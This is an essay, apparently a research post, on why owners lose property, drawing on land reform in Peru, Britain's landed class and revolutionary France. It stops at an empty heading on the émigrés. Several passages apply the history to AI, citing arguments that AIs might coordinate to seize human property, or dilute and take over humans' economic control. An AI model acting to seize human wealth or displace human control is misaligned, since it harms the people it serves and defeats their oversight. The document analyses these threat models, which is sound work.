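One answer is that people see capital differently from land. Mill argued that machinery and materials exist because somebody once worked and then refrained from spending the proceeds, and that each later owner has had to keep refraining. Workers gain less from this than the heirs do, but they are still far better off than if nobody had saved. Essential Scholars' *The Essential John Stuart Mill* (2023) traces the idea of abstinence to the economist Nassau William Senior, and says that Mill regarded the fruits of labour and abstinence as unassailable. This might explain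 why savers are secure in their property. It does much less to explain why someone who inherits a fortune and merely doesn't squander it would be, and Mill himself wanted to limit how much any one person could inherit. Yet heirs to shares seem about as secure as the people who saved to buy them.

A better reply is that people need someone identifiable to resent. Tocqueville's peasant deals with the same neighbours at the river, where they charge a toll, at the market, where they sell him the right to sell his own produce, and at the mill. A factory worker doesn't hand over dividends himself. The company pays them to thousands of shareholders he couldn't name, who may include his own pension fund. As Holmes reads Tocqueville, people accept hardship as misfortune when they cannot tell who gains from it, but call it injustice when they can. The French authorities helped people identify whom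 to blame. In a dispute over the grain trade in 1772, the king and the high court of Toulouse blamed each other for the people's misery, and the central government tried to find out who was rich in every village.

Holmes's account suggests that a sharp line between the group and outsiders provoked people, even if some could cross it. Commoners did become nobles in France, and this made those left behind more bitter, because it showed them that they might have risen too. The English upper class was harder to enter, but its boundary was so vague that many commoners could believe they already belonged.

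This reply saves the theory but also weakens it, because visibility now matters as much as function. It implies that an idle owner is safe if nobody notices him, and that even a useful owner may be at risk if he collects his money in person. It also makes the prediction narrower. Among owners who do nothing, those who collect directly from the people who work should lose their property first, and anonymous shareholders last. Russia fits even this version poorly, since the Bolsheviks took factories from their shareholders as well as land from the nobles.

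## The view that owners lose their land when they lose the state

The political scientist Michael Albertus thinks control of the state explains which landowners lost their land, something resentment alone can't explain. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), he argues that rulers take land when they neither belong to the landed elite nor depend on it, which he calls an elite split, and when no other institution is strong enough to stop them. Pressure from the countryside makes this more likely. Whether the owners work is not a factor in his theory.

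The second condition matters because rulers who want to take land often fail. *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of the book, gives the usual reasons: the legislature cuts off funding, landowners have captured the bureaucracy, or a court strikes the programme down. Dictators are least likely to face these obstacles, followed by democratic governments with few checks on their power.

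### What a ruler gains by taking land

In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), an article on Peru, Albertus explains why a dictator with no ties to the landowners might take their land instead of accepting their bribes and leaving them alone. A new dictator depends on the people who put him in power, often fellow officers, and they have just watched him betray the previous government. They know the old elite will offer him money and support to keep things as they were. If he takes the elite's land, he gives up that offer and has nobody to turn to if the officers abandon him, so they have more reason to trust him. He also ruins a rival that could pay for the next coup, and he can give the land to peasants who might otherwise organise against him.

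The more powerful the elite, the more taking its land reassures the officers, while taking land from harmless people would not reassure them at all. This is almost the reverse of Tocqueville's account, in which the French came to hate their nobles after the nobles had stopped governing. The argument also implies that a dictator whose backers come from the landed elite will leave its land alone, as the Somoza family did in Nicaragua. Augusto Pinochet even returned land that the previous government of Chile had taken.

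Albertus finds that Latin American autocrats who carried out large-scale expropriations of land, natural resources or banks between 1935 and 2008 stayed in office for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all autocrats in the region. That fits his theory, but a ruler who lasts longer has more time to expropriate, so the comparison doesn't show that expropriation kept anyone in power.

### Peru after 1968

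In 1961 the largest 1 per cent of Peru's landowners held 80 per cent of the private land, while the 83 per cent of farmers with five hectares or less held 6 per cent. On many highland estates, indigenous families worked for the owner in return for small plots. The owner usually wanted them at sowing and harvest, when their own crops needed them too. President Fernando Belaúnde had promised land reform and got a law through Congress in 1964, but landowning interests added so many changes that it was nearly useless.

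The army had long protected these owners. Rich families had raised money to bribe officers and support a coup, and in the 1960s they bought bonds to pay for fighting guerrillas in the Andes. They also closely watched the army's budget. Pedro Beltrán, a prime minister who was also president of the landowners' association, ordered the Center for Advanced Military Studies to stop teaching non-military subjects, which by then included agrarian reform. This angered the officers. When General Juan Velasco seized power in October 1968, the four colonels central to his plot all came from the provinces, mostly from poor families.

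A 1969 decree made all holdings above 150 hectares on the coast, and above 15 to 55 hectares in the highlands, liable to expropriation. The government took mills, machinery and animals along with the land, starting with the profitable sugar estates of the northern coast. By 1980 it had taken about 15,000 properties, covering more than eight million hectares and 45 per cent of all agricultural land.

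Owners were supposed to receive the value they had declared for tax, which was often far below the market price. Albertus cites an estimate by the anthropologist Enrique Mayer that compensation came to about 10 per cent of the land's 1967 market value, with 73 per cent of it in government bonds. Inflation then made the bonds nearly worthless. If they had been worth nothing, owners would have received only the cash, about 3 per cent of the land's market value. Special agrarian tribunals at first refused to hear challenges to expropriation, on the ground that it was a decision for the executive. That rule changed in 1974, but the tribunals ruled against the litigant in 80 per cent of the 501 expropriation cases they decided.

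Albertus compared expropriations across Peru's 23 departments from 1969 to 1980 to find out whom the generals were targeting. He measured the inequality of landholding in each with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all farms are the same size and approaches 1 when a few owners have nearly all the land. An increase in inequality from one standard deviation below average to one above doubled the rate of expropriation, which meant about 600 more properties in a typical department over the whole period. Departments with more large estates also lost more. When he tested the rival explanations together, none of peasant poverty, guerrilla violence in 1965 or support for the opposition party APRA made a significant difference.

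Part of this result follows from the decree itself, because a law that takes farms above a certain size will take more of them where there are more large farms, regardless of motive. Albertus concedes that the figures would look the same if the officers had simply hated the oligarchy. He doubts that explanation because the officers' views were too varied to form an ideology, and because the pattern continued after 1975 under General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, whom few scholars regard as equally hostile to the oligarchy.

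The choice of recipients is better evidence of the generals' motives. Most of the land went to people who already worked on the estates and could have organised against the regime, and they usually received it as members of large cooperatives. Most landless labourers and many indigenous communities got nothing, which suggests that concern for the poor was not the government's main motive. Meanwhile, the army doubled in size and its funding more than quintupled.

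Peru is evidence against the view that useful owners are safe from expropriation. Its sugar companies had mills and valuable exports, yet they were among the first to lose their land, before many highland landlords who lived on unpaid labour. However, the companies' high output doesn't prove that their shareholders were useful, since hired managers may have done all the work.

The reform also bears on Assadi's claim that robbing one group of owners frightens the rest. The size limits set smaller landowners against larger ones, and in 1975 the government lowered the limits to 50 hectares on the coast and 30 in the highlands. A coastal farmer with 100 hectares, who had been under the limit in 1969, was now over it. He would have been right to feel threatened by the first seizures, but the owners who escaped the first round did not stop the second.

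### Why dictators take more land than voters do

*Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, another chapter of Albertus's book, counts 54 episodes of land redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. More than 80 per cent happened when elites were split and rulers faced weak constraints, and nearly all the exceptions were minor. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites Albertus's estimate that Latin American governments took and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008.

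The 80 per cent figure means little by itself. If four-fifths of all governments had combined an elite split with weak constraints, four-fifths of the reforms would have occurred under them by chance. To address this, Albertus also ran a global statistical analysis of the years since 1900, and again found that redistribution was most frequent when both conditions held.

Albertus's most disputed finding is that dictatorships redistribute more land than democracies do. He writes in the book's *Introduction* that democracy is in many cases "a friend and savior of large landowners". Much depends on how he defines redistribution, which Kay (2019) examines in *Land Reform in Latin America*, a review of the book. Albertus counts only land that a government takes for less than its market value, or for nothing, and gives to people with little land. If the government pays the full price, he calls it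 land negotiation, and if it settles people on public land, he calls it colonization. A democracy whose courts insist on full payment can therefore hardly redistribute land, so the finding is partly true by definition. This is still the right definition for a landowner, because he fears losing his land without being paid for it.

Kay asks whether Albertus considers how far autocracies have prevented or reversed land reforms. He also reports that Ethan Kapstein, who studied American support for land reform during the Cold War, found no strong evidence that authoritarian governments were more likely to carry it out. Bagnall's *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (2025) may explain the disagreement. His dataset covers 101 developing countries from 1945 to 2020 and contains 123 reforms. He classes 86 as market-oriented, meaning that they relied on voluntary transfers and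 protected property rights, and these were associated with democracy. The other 37 involved expropriation, collectivisation or state allocation and were concentrated under authoritarian governments. Kapstein could therefore be right about land reform in general and Albertus about expropriation.

Two of Bagnall's other results fit the theory less well. State-oriented reforms were more common under left-leaning leaders, which suggests that rulers' beliefs matter as well as who supports them. Authoritarian regimes that carried out no reform also tended to endure, so dictators can evidently survive without expropriating landlords.

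According to *Elite Splits and Redistribution under Autocracy*, the book's chapter on Peru, Venezuela's democratic governments mostly bought land or settled people on public land, whereas redistribution came under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, as the regime grew more autocratic. But Kay notes that Chávez's reform did not radically change the country's very unequal distribution of land, so an autocrat who takes some estates may leave most large owners in place.

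All this conflicts with a well-known theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. As Albertus describes it, the rich and the government act as one, and they share their wealth only when they would otherwise expect to lose more to a revolt. Suppose an elite owns land worth 100 and faces a 30 per cent chance of losing it all in a revolution. Its expected loss is 30, so it would give up 20 to prevent the revolt. If the chance were only 10 per cent, it would refuse. The elite fears democracy in this model because poor voters can demand redistribution every year, even when there is no danger of revolt.

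The theory has some support. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* finds that in Russian districts with a history of unrest, peasants received less representation in the zemstvo, a form of local self-government that Tsar Alexander II introduced. This fits the model because peasants who can revolt at any time can hold the elite to its promises without having seats on a council. However, this is evidence about political representation, not about who lost their land. Acemoglu and Robinson also say that dictatorships hostile to the rich are outside the scope of their model. Such governments aren't rare. Twelve of eighteen Latin American countries had at least one large-scale expropriation of land, natural resources or banks under an autocrat between 1935 and 2008.

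Both sides may be right if voters and dictators take different things. Davies and colleagues argue that democracies usually tax income every year and leave most property with its owners, while dictators redistribute the property itself. In their model, a person's income after tax is

$$Y_i = (1-\tau)L_i + \tau\bar{L}$$

where $L_i$ is the income from that person's land, $\bar{L}$ is the national average and $\tau$ is the tax rate. The autocrat sets the rate at 0. For simplicity, they assume that a democratic majority would set it at 1 and share all income equally. Suppose the autocrat gives a supporter enough land to yield 30 when the average is 10. The supporter keeps 30 as long as the autocrat survives, but would have only 10 under democracy. The gift therefore gives him a reason to defend the regime, which an equal cash payment to everyone would not do.

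For the same reason, a dictator who seizes land may give it to his rich supporters and make the country less equal. The expropriated owners lose whether or not the poor gain. Democracies can take land too. In his dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution* (2011), Albertus found that they redistributed over the long run if the elite was already weak when democracy began, for example after a revolution.

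The historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, the collapse of states and pandemics, and hardly ever from peaceful policy. Peru's landlords lost almost everything without any of these. This need not contradict Scheidel's claim, which is about inequality across a whole society, because a government can ruin one class of owners while leaving much of the rural poor as badly off as before.

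### Whether owners could have seen it coming

An explanation based on elite splits would be much more useful to owners if they could recognise a split before they lost their land. It also risks being circular, because any government that has just expropriated its landlords will look independent of them. Albertus has to judge how far the supporters of each government in his data overlapped with the landed elite, and historians who make such judgments usually know whether that government went on to expropriate land.

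*Actors, Interests, and the Origins of Elite Splits*, an earlier chapter, partly addresses this difficulty by describing what causes splits. Rulers, especially soldiers, may want a state that landowners cannot control. The economy may diversify, so that land is no longer the main source of wealth. Rulers and landowners may belong to different ethnic groups, or a foreign army may occupy the country, as the Americans did in Japan after 1945. Owners could observe all these conditions in advance. But ethnic differences and new industries can exist for generations without any seizure of land, so they indicate which owners are exposed but not when those owners will lose their land.

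Peru's landowners had clear warnings by 1968. The colonels' backgrounds were known, the army was teaching its officers about agrarian reform, and Beltrán had taken the courses seriously enough to try to stop them. Yet the reform surprised the landowners as well as angering them. They had reason to feel safe, since the army had overthrown governments on their behalf for decades and had put down peasant revolts a few years before its officers seized the estates in 1969.

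A fairer test would classify each new government using only information from before it took power, such as whether its leaders owned estates and who had paid for their coup. The people classifying the governments would not know which ones later took land. If they could still identify most of the expropriators, landowners could use the theory to anticipate expropriation.

### A state that no longer needs its people

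*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) and the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) make a similar argument about AI. Both hold that states look after their citizens largely because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, prosperous customers and loyal soldiers. Workers could therefore put pressure on a government by going on strike, and soldiers could do so by refusing to obey it. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, governments would lose little by ignoring what people wanted. Voters might keep their constitution and elections but would have much less power to defend them.

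Kulveit also says there are few or no examples of a group that lost all its economic power but kept its political power, and he cites the European aristocracy as one that lost both. In Peru, the great families lost political power first. They still had their newspapers, banks and export businesses when they lost control of the army, but their wealth did not protect them. This is discouraging for people who expect shares to give them influence once their wages are gone, because the Peruvian elite owned far more of its country than most shareholders ever will.

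The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel about inequality after full automation. If AIs can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital even without seizing it. If humans "are not losing their wealth fast enough", he thinks AIs would coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's. He writes that this has commonly happened to groups that had little power but a large share of the wealth, though he doesn't name any.

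Mowshowitz also considers cases in which humans stay in charge. If voters kept real control over capital, he expects they would redistribute heavily and tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If a small group of people controlled the AIs, everyone else's property would depend on what that group decided. So even if the AIs took nothing, most owners could still lose their property to whoever controlled the state.

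The history of land reform supports only part of his prediction. Albertus names ethnic difference as one source of splits between elites, and the difference between humans and AIs would be at least as easy to see. But the Peruvian generals attacked the landowners largely because the landowners were dangerous. People who owned a great deal but could not organise a coup, pay for an army or control the press would not be rivals to anyone, and ruining them would do little to reassure a ruler's supporters. The ruler would still have a reason to take their property if he needed something to give his supporters.

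On this reasoning, human owners would be in most danger during the transition, when they were still rich and strong enough to threaten whoever controlled the AI systems but could no longer control that person or group. Later they would be less of a threat and might have less to take, but they would be unable to resist a government that wanted what they had left.

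## The view that owners keep their property but lose their share

Unlike Peru's great landowners, England's never lost their estates by decree. Many of their descendants are still rich, but they no longer run the country. Their decline looks more like dilution, in which owners keep their property but their share of total wealth falls. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that humans should expect dilution in a competitive AI economy, even if they start out owning all the capital and everything stays peaceful.

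### Why old owners miss the new wealth

Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland, which gave a steady, predictable yield. Factories and railways were riskier but paid better, and industrialists could keep building more, so industrialists who began with far less wealth than the landowners soon overtook them. They could also get good terms from landowners, because few people knew how to run a factory and many landowners had sites to let. In an AI economy, the new assets might be computing power, AI systems, or something nobody has thought of yet.

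The landowners could in theory have mortgaged their estates and bought a stake in every new industry. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work in practice, because most of the growth comes from new firms, while an index fund holds established ones. Even a professional investor can't buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. Many fast-growing firms also need little outside money. An early industrialist might borrow enough for one mine and pay for the next out of the first one's profits, without selling a share to a landowner. Citizens who received an index fund as universal basic capital would have the same difficulty.

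Owners also lose part of the gain when they can't tell what their property is worth to someone else. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge nearly everything the tenant produced beyond what he needed to live on. Suppose instead that two manufacturers each want to rent a site for a mill, and a site is worth 200 a year to one and 120 to the other. A landlord who knew this would charge each the full amount. If he knows only about farming and charges both 120, the first manufacturer keeps 80 a year, which he can put towards another mill. According to the essay, independent AIs would probably build up their own capital in this way, even if human owners act together as a monopoly.

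Finally, people may lose control of what they still own. A shareholder with a tiny stake in each of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them, while the managers of each company think about it all day. According to the essay, investors can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses, and AI managers will probably be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another. Humans could therefore lose practical control of the economy long before they lose most of their share in it.

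Expert managers don't always displace owners, though. George North, a graduate of an agricultural college, became land agent on the Duke of Wellington's estate at Stratfield Saye in Hampshire in 1892. He found that every farm tenant was getting a 30 per cent discount on rent, whether they needed it or not. By 1900 he was negotiating with each tenant separately, and both discounts and arrears had fallen. The fourth duke, who inherited that year and was mainly interested in fox hunting and shooting, benefited from knowledge he probably didn't have. But North worked for the duke and had no prospect of starting a rival estate with what he learned.

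One reader of the essay argued similarly that if humans can build fully loyal AIs as capable as any independent ones, those AIs could find the new investments and watch the managers, and humans would probably keep most of the capital. It would be as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with the loyalty of a share of industrialists and workers equal to their share of the capital.

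Another objection is that AIs might have no way to acquire capital. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, which uses the aristocracy as a comparison, pointed out that the people who gained on the aristocrats did so by earning wages. If anyone can copy an AI cheaply, competition between the copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more than this until they had saturated the labour market, and that regulation could limit their numbers. Dilution therefore depends partly on whether AIs can keep some of what they earn, and we can't learn that from the history of landowners.

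### How fast a share shrinks

The essay argues that even a small leak is enough. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of their share that the original owners lose in each round of growth, and $g$ the growth of total wealth per round. If they start with all the wealth, $W_0$, their share $S_n$ and their wealth $W_n$ after $n$ rounds are

$$S_n = (1-\lambda)^n, \qquad W_n = W_0\,[(1+g)(1-\lambda)]^n$$

With a leak of 1 per cent a round, the original owners lose half their share after about 69 rounds. But if total wealth grows by 10 per cent a round, their wealth still grows by 8.9 per cent, because 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089. After 69 rounds, total wealth is about 718 times what it was at the start, and the original owners are about 359 times as rich. They would become poorer in absolute terms only if the leak exceeded about 9 per cent a round.

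The result depends heavily on whether owners leak 1 per cent of everything they hold or 1 per cent of the growth on it. The essay's phrase, 1 per cent of "value", could mean either. The essay also includes a guess, without data, that incumbents capture less than half of the value in a growing economy. The table assumes that total wealth grows by 10 per cent a round.

| What the owners lose each round | Growth of their wealth per round | Rounds until their share halves |
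|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of their share | 8.9 per cent | 69 |
| 1 per cent of the growth on their property | 9.9 per cent | 762 |
| Half of that growth | 5 per cent | 15 |
| All of that growth | None | 7 |

The last row describes an owner who invests as well as everyone else but spends the whole return. People who live entirely off capital have to spend some of their return, so they would fall behind AIs that reinvested everything, even if nobody outwitted them.

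The time these rounds take also depends on how fast the economy grows. Hanson says today's economy doubles every fifteen years. At that rate, a round of 10 per cent growth takes about two years and 69 rounds take about 142 years, which is close to the century or two in which, according to the essay, the aristocracy faded. Hanson thinks a robot economy might double every month, in which case the same 69 rounds would take less than ten months.

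Being 359 times as rich would probably make up for losing half the economy when buying manufactured goods, but it may not be enough for things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, an owner's fortune would buy only half as much land after 69 rounds, and about a thousandth as much after 690. The essay itself warns that AIs might price humans out of energy. People who already owned the land they needed would not have to buy it, but they might have to pay taxes on its new value.

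### Britain's landowners after 1870

Britain is a good case for studying dilution because its landowners started with a huge share of the country and no revolution followed. In 1873, fewer than 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the United Kingdom, according to The Spectator (1963). The economic historian Eric L. Jones writes that by the 1870s estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England.

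A long agricultural depression followed, and average rents per acre fell by 29 per cent between 1877 and 1901. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, rents fell by 45 per cent between 1873 and 1894, and even then the estate had trouble finding tenants. This was worse than dilution for anyone who owned only farmland, because they lost income, while the original owners in the calculation above still grow richer, though more slowly than the economy.

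Taxes added to the pressure. The 1894 budget raised death duties, and the "People's Budget" of 1909 made landowners fear that heavier taxes would follow. Land sales surged from 1910, perhaps more because of this fear than because of tax bills already due. F. M. L. Thompson, the leading historian of the English landed classes, doubted that death duties did much to drive sales by the greatest aristocrats. Other sellers faced several pressures at once. In March 1920, the eighth Duke of Rutland sold 13,300 acres around Belvoir Castle in 640 lots. Goadby Marwood History, a local history site, attributes the sale to old debts from rebuilding the castle after a fire, falling farm income and post-war taxation.

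Historians disagree about how much land changed hands. In 1921 the Estates Gazette, a property journal, announced that a quarter of the land in England and Wales had been sold in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a conference paper on the sales, says this would amount to six to eight million acres if accurate. The historian Mark Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* (2007), gives the orthodox figure as about six million acres between 1910 and 1921. That is about half a million acres a year, whereas six million in four years would be 1.5 million a year. John Beckett and Michael Turner have challenged even the orthodox account, and Thompson has published a reply.

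The growth of owner-occupied farms provides a rough check. *The Tenure of Agricultural Land* reports *The Tenure of Agricultural Land* (1925)

 a statement of December 1924 that owner-occupiers had doubled in five years and held about 25 per cent of the farmed area. If their land had doubled along with their numbers, about an eighth of the farmed area had passed to them. That is a large transfer, but only half of what the Estates Gazette claimed, although some of the land sold must have gone to other buyers.

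Owners who sold were not necessarily ruined. Many held their estates under family settlements that limited their right to sell. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 let them sell the land and reinvest the money, which remained part of the settlement. Farmers who already rented the land bought most of the gentry estates that came up for sale, at high prices that wartime support for grain helped sustain. The government withdrew this support in 1921, and average rents fell by another 26 per cent by 1936. 1919 was therefore a good time to sell land and invest elsewhere.

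Rothery examined the probate records of 250 gentry landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left more than £19 million in personal wealth outside family settlements, an average of about £78,000 each. Their wealth did not collapse during the depression. It peaked among those who died between 1910 and 1919, at an average of about £141,000. Rothery concludes that the gentry kept up their wealth by moving it from land into safer investments.

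This conflicts with the London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of David Cannadine's book, which describes a financial collapse between 1875 and 1925 that wiped out the squires but spared more of the great aristocrats. Both accounts may be right about different families. Rothery's sample overrepresents the richer gentry, and the ten richest people left more than a third of the money. He also found no probate record for another 41 heads of families, some of whom may have had little to leave. Until 1926 probate records left out settled property, so a family that took land out of its settlement and sold it could look richer without having gained anything.

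Some aristocrats already owned the new kinds of capital. The Earl of Carnarvon supported his Highclere estate with rents from other counties and income from coal mines, and the rent from one colliery on his Nottinghamshire land more than doubled in the five years to 1924. All twenty-six ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four disappeared. The essay is right that the landowners lost their dominance, but its claim that they missed opportunities fits some families much better than others.

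### Rich families without a ruling class

Barnett finds this history reassuring because aristocrats could prosper while their class declined. Many of them invested in the new industries, and those who didn't could still enjoy a higher standard of living. He thinks humans could similarly benefit from an AI economy even if they held little of the wealth or power.

The essay largely agrees about living standards. It suggests that a moderately rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several centuries ago, and that humans might live in great abundance while their share of the economy approached zero. The concern it raises is that humans would no longer decide what happened. Barnett minds this much less because he thinks sophisticated AIs could deserve a share in shaping the future, as human children do when they grow up.

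His optimism also applies only to what he calls peaceful disempowerment, which by definition excludes cases where AIs steal humanity's wealth or take away everyone's legal rights. The British aristocracy declined without suffering either, which shows that such a decline is possible but not how likely it is.

The landed families did lose political power. According to the London Review of Books, they had built a state, a legal system, a church and an army to suit their needs, and filled the top posts themselves. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation. The families' influence faded more slowly than their formal power. Thompson argues in *F.M.L. Thompson looks at the long run of the English aristocracy* that aristocratic manners and influence remained extremely powerful until total war put an end to this in 1939 or 1940, and he mentions a partial revival later.

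The order of events is encouraging for owners. The aristocracy lost its veto before the great land sales of 1918 to 1921, so it still owned a great deal of land when it could no longer block laws. Governments taxed the land but did not confiscate it. *The Failure of Land Reform in Twentieth-Century England* goes further, arguing that the state failed to tax and control the land market for the common good, and that private property had triumphed by the end of the century. Some landlords later had to sell the freeholds of leased homes, but they received payment.

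### Whether a smaller share is safer

Dilution reduces what an attacker can gain, so a smaller human share lowered the AIs' temptation to seize property in the earlier calculation. It also reduces what owners can spend on lawyers, lobbying or weapons. Which effect matters more depends on who defends the property.

Suppose owners hold 10 per cent of all wealth and can inflict losses equal to a fifth of their holdings on anyone who attacks them. An attacker would gain 10 per cent of all wealth and lose 2 per cent. If the owners' share falls to 1 per cent, the attacker would gain 1 per cent and lose 0.2 per cent, so robbing them is still worthwhile. But if courts, police or other owners would impose a loss of 2 per cent however much the owners held, robbery is worthwhile only when the owners' share is 10 per cent. Dilution therefore makes owners safer if others will still defend them, but does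 little for owners who have to defend themselves.

British landowners had plenty of such allies. Tenants who bought their farms had their own reason to oppose confiscation. Newly rich families bought country estates, sent their children to the same schools and married into the old families. The ninth Duke of Marlborough helped rescue his indebted estate by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American heiress. Old and new owners became harder to tell apart, so an attack on inherited wealth would have threatened many people who had made their own money.

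The sales also made the old families less conspicuous. A landlord who sold his farms and bought securities no longer collected rent from his neighbours, even if he was as idle as before. Land reform became less controversial after 1918, partly because farming was in decline and landowners attracted less hostility. This fits the earlier suggestion that people resent owners they can see, though the effect of visibility is hard to separate from the effect of having so many new owners.

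Humans could not count on marrying into the new elite, although Barnett suggests that some might join it by uploading their minds to computers. Human property might also remain attractive to AIs even after its share of total wealth had become tiny. A steel manufacturer had little use for a duke's remaining farms because he could build elsewhere, but if AIs needed ever more land and energy, they might want the places where humans lived.

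## Whether idleness was the reason: France, 1789–1825

France ought to be the best case for the functional view, since Sieyès, Saint-Simon and Tocqueville all had French nobles in mind. Between 1789 and 1793, revolutionary governments took the Church's land, the lords' feudal dues, and the estates of émigrés, who had left the country during the Revolution. Each seizure had its own laws, and many owners who lost under one law escaped the others. This makes it possible to compare idleness with two other explanations for the seizures, the state's debts and the owners' disloyalty in war.

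### Church land and the state's debts

On 2 November 1789, the National Constituent Assembly put all Church property at the nation's disposal. The Assembly had inherited the monarchy's debts and hoped to pay them without new taxes. Sixty per cent of the deputies voted in favour and 36 per cent against, according to Luna (2002), *El "mayor acontecimiento de la Revolución"*, a review of Bernard Bodinier and Éric Teyssier's history of the land sales. The measure's leading supporters were Bishop Talleyrand and the Count of Mirabeau.

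Sieyès had exempted the clergy from his attack on the idle, yet they were the first to lose their land, whether they preached, taught or only prayed. A defender of the functional view could reply that most of this land had belonged to monasteries and senior clergy. Parish priests, who best fitted Sieyès's picture of a working profession, had held much less.

Selling so much land would take years, so the government issued assignats, bonds that the holder could exchange for confiscated property. If it owed a lender 1,000 livres, it could pay him with a 1,000-livre assignat, which he could use to buy a meadow that had belonged to an abbey. The state would then have paid its debt with land that had cost it nothing. This worked only while the land was worth at least as much as the assignats in circulation. The government printed more assignats than the land could cover, and they turned into ordinary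 paper money, which had lost all its value by February 1796.

Buyers who paid in instalments benefited from the inflation. Someone who bid 1,000 livres might pay half at once and the rest after assignats had lost nine-tenths of their value. The second half would cost only 50 livres in coin, making 550 in all. Even so, church land seems to have sold for close to its estimated value, according to Luna. Émigré land fetched a smaller share of its value because the state sold most of it later, when inflation was worst.

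Historians disagree about how much the state gained. Luna says it received large sums and paid off the monarchy's creditors. Finley, Franck and Johnson (2020), in *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, find no evidence that the central government recovered much from the sale of Church land. Both could be right if the state repaid its creditors in paper that was losing value. Those creditors would then also have lost part of their wealth, without any law confiscating it.

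Debt remained a motive after the war began in 1792. The *Loi relative aux bâtimens occupés par les ci-devant Capucins de Bordeaux*, a law of that August about a former Capuchin convent, states that the confiscated property was security for assignats issued to clear the nation's debts and pay for the war. It concludes that any delay in selling the property would harm the public.

### Orders that taught and nursed

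The treatment of religious orders comes closest to a fair test of the functional view. Contemplative monks and nuns spent their lives in prayer, while members of other orders taught children or nursed the sick. Neither group could have defended its property by force. If being useful protected owners, the teaching and nursing orders should have been treated better than the contemplative ones.

At least some deputies cared about idleness when the Assembly suppressed religious orders. On 13 February 1790, it adopted Isaac Le Chapelier's *Décret concernant le sort des religieux et des maisons hospitalières*, which suppressed the orders whose members took solemn vows but for the time being left alone the houses that taught or cared for the sick. During the debate, one deputy asked for an honourable exception for orders that served the poor and the sick. He would also have kept a few strict contemplative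 monasteries, as long as there were too few of them to encourage laziness.

The monarchy had instead judged religious houses by size. Aulard's *La Révolution française et les congrégations* (1903) describes a royal commission, active from 1766 to 1780, that set a minimum size for a house. Under that rule, a large abbey devoted to prayer was safer than a small house of teachers.

The teaching societies' reprieve lasted two and a half years. On 18 August 1792, the *Décret relatif à la suppression des congrégations séculières et des confréries* dissolved the secular congregations, including the Brothers of the Christian Schools and every other society devoted to teaching or training teachers. The deputies hadn't judged their members useless. A committee report acknowledged that many of them had grown old in the service of humanity and had earned a veteran's retirement.

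Politics affected the timing. According to *Le serment de liberté et d'égalité en Maine-et-Loire*, the deputies first voted for the law on 6 April 1792, but Louis XVI suspended it. It took effect only after the monarchy fell on 10 August. Men from the dissolved congregations had to prove that they had sworn a loyalty oath before they could draw their pensions, but women did not. Still, the April vote came two weeks before France declared war on Austria, so disloyalty in wartime cannot fully explain the law.

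The test also has flaws. Contemplative orders took solemn vows, which some teaching societies, such as the Oratory, did not require. Many deputies disliked the vows themselves, so their hostility to contemplative orders may not have been about idleness. The financial motive is even harder to separate from idleness, because a bankrupt government would have wanted a rich abbey's land whatever its monks did. When the Assembly discussed pensions for former monks, one deputy objected to any scheme that paid more to members of rich houses, because it would cost the nation the benefits it expected from selling Church land.

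Still, this evidence counts against the functional view, because usefulness delayed the end of the teaching societies but did not prevent it. They probably lasted longer because they were hard to replace. Luna notes that the revolutionary government disrupted medical care when it took over the hospitals' property, and then had to try to undo the damage.

Bodinier's *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure* (1991), a study of a department in Normandy, reports that the revolutionary government sold hospital property there in 1795 and gave the hospitals émigré estates as compensation. The restored monarchy then returned those estates to the émigrés. The hospital at Louviers sued one of them to keep a 253-hectare farm, and the case was still unsettled in 1832. The hospital was plainly more useful than an absent nobleman, but he had more powerful allies under the restored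 monarchy.

### The end of feudal dues

The best evidence for the functional view is the abolition of feudal dues. On the night of 4 August 1789, the Assembly voted to abolish the feudal system. It declared some of the dues redeemable, so peasants had to keep paying them until they bought out the lord's right. Hardly anyone paid, according to Bodinier, and on 17 July 1793 the government abolished the remaining dues without compensation.

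The Church also collected these payments. Tocqueville notes that a convent was usually the lord of the village where it stood, and that the Church had its own mills, ovens and wine-presses, which villagers had to use. Some owners worked hard to increase their income from dues. Finley and colleagues cite the clergy of Sainte-Radegonde in Poitiers, who in 1785 hired a professional to search for forgotten rights. He received 2,000 livres a year and half of whatever he recovered. His work made the clergy richer without adding to the harvest, so they were still idle owners in the sense that matters here.

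Tocqueville's explanation, that peasants hated paying neighbours who no longer governed them, fits the abolition of dues much better than debt or disloyalty. Debt doesn't explain it, because the treasury gained nothing when peasants stopped paying their lords, and the state gave up dues that it might have collected itself on former Church estates. Disloyalty doesn't explain it either, because loyal lords lost their dues too. But most lords also owned farms and woods outright, and in 1793 the government didn't take these from a lord simply for being idle.

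### The émigrés

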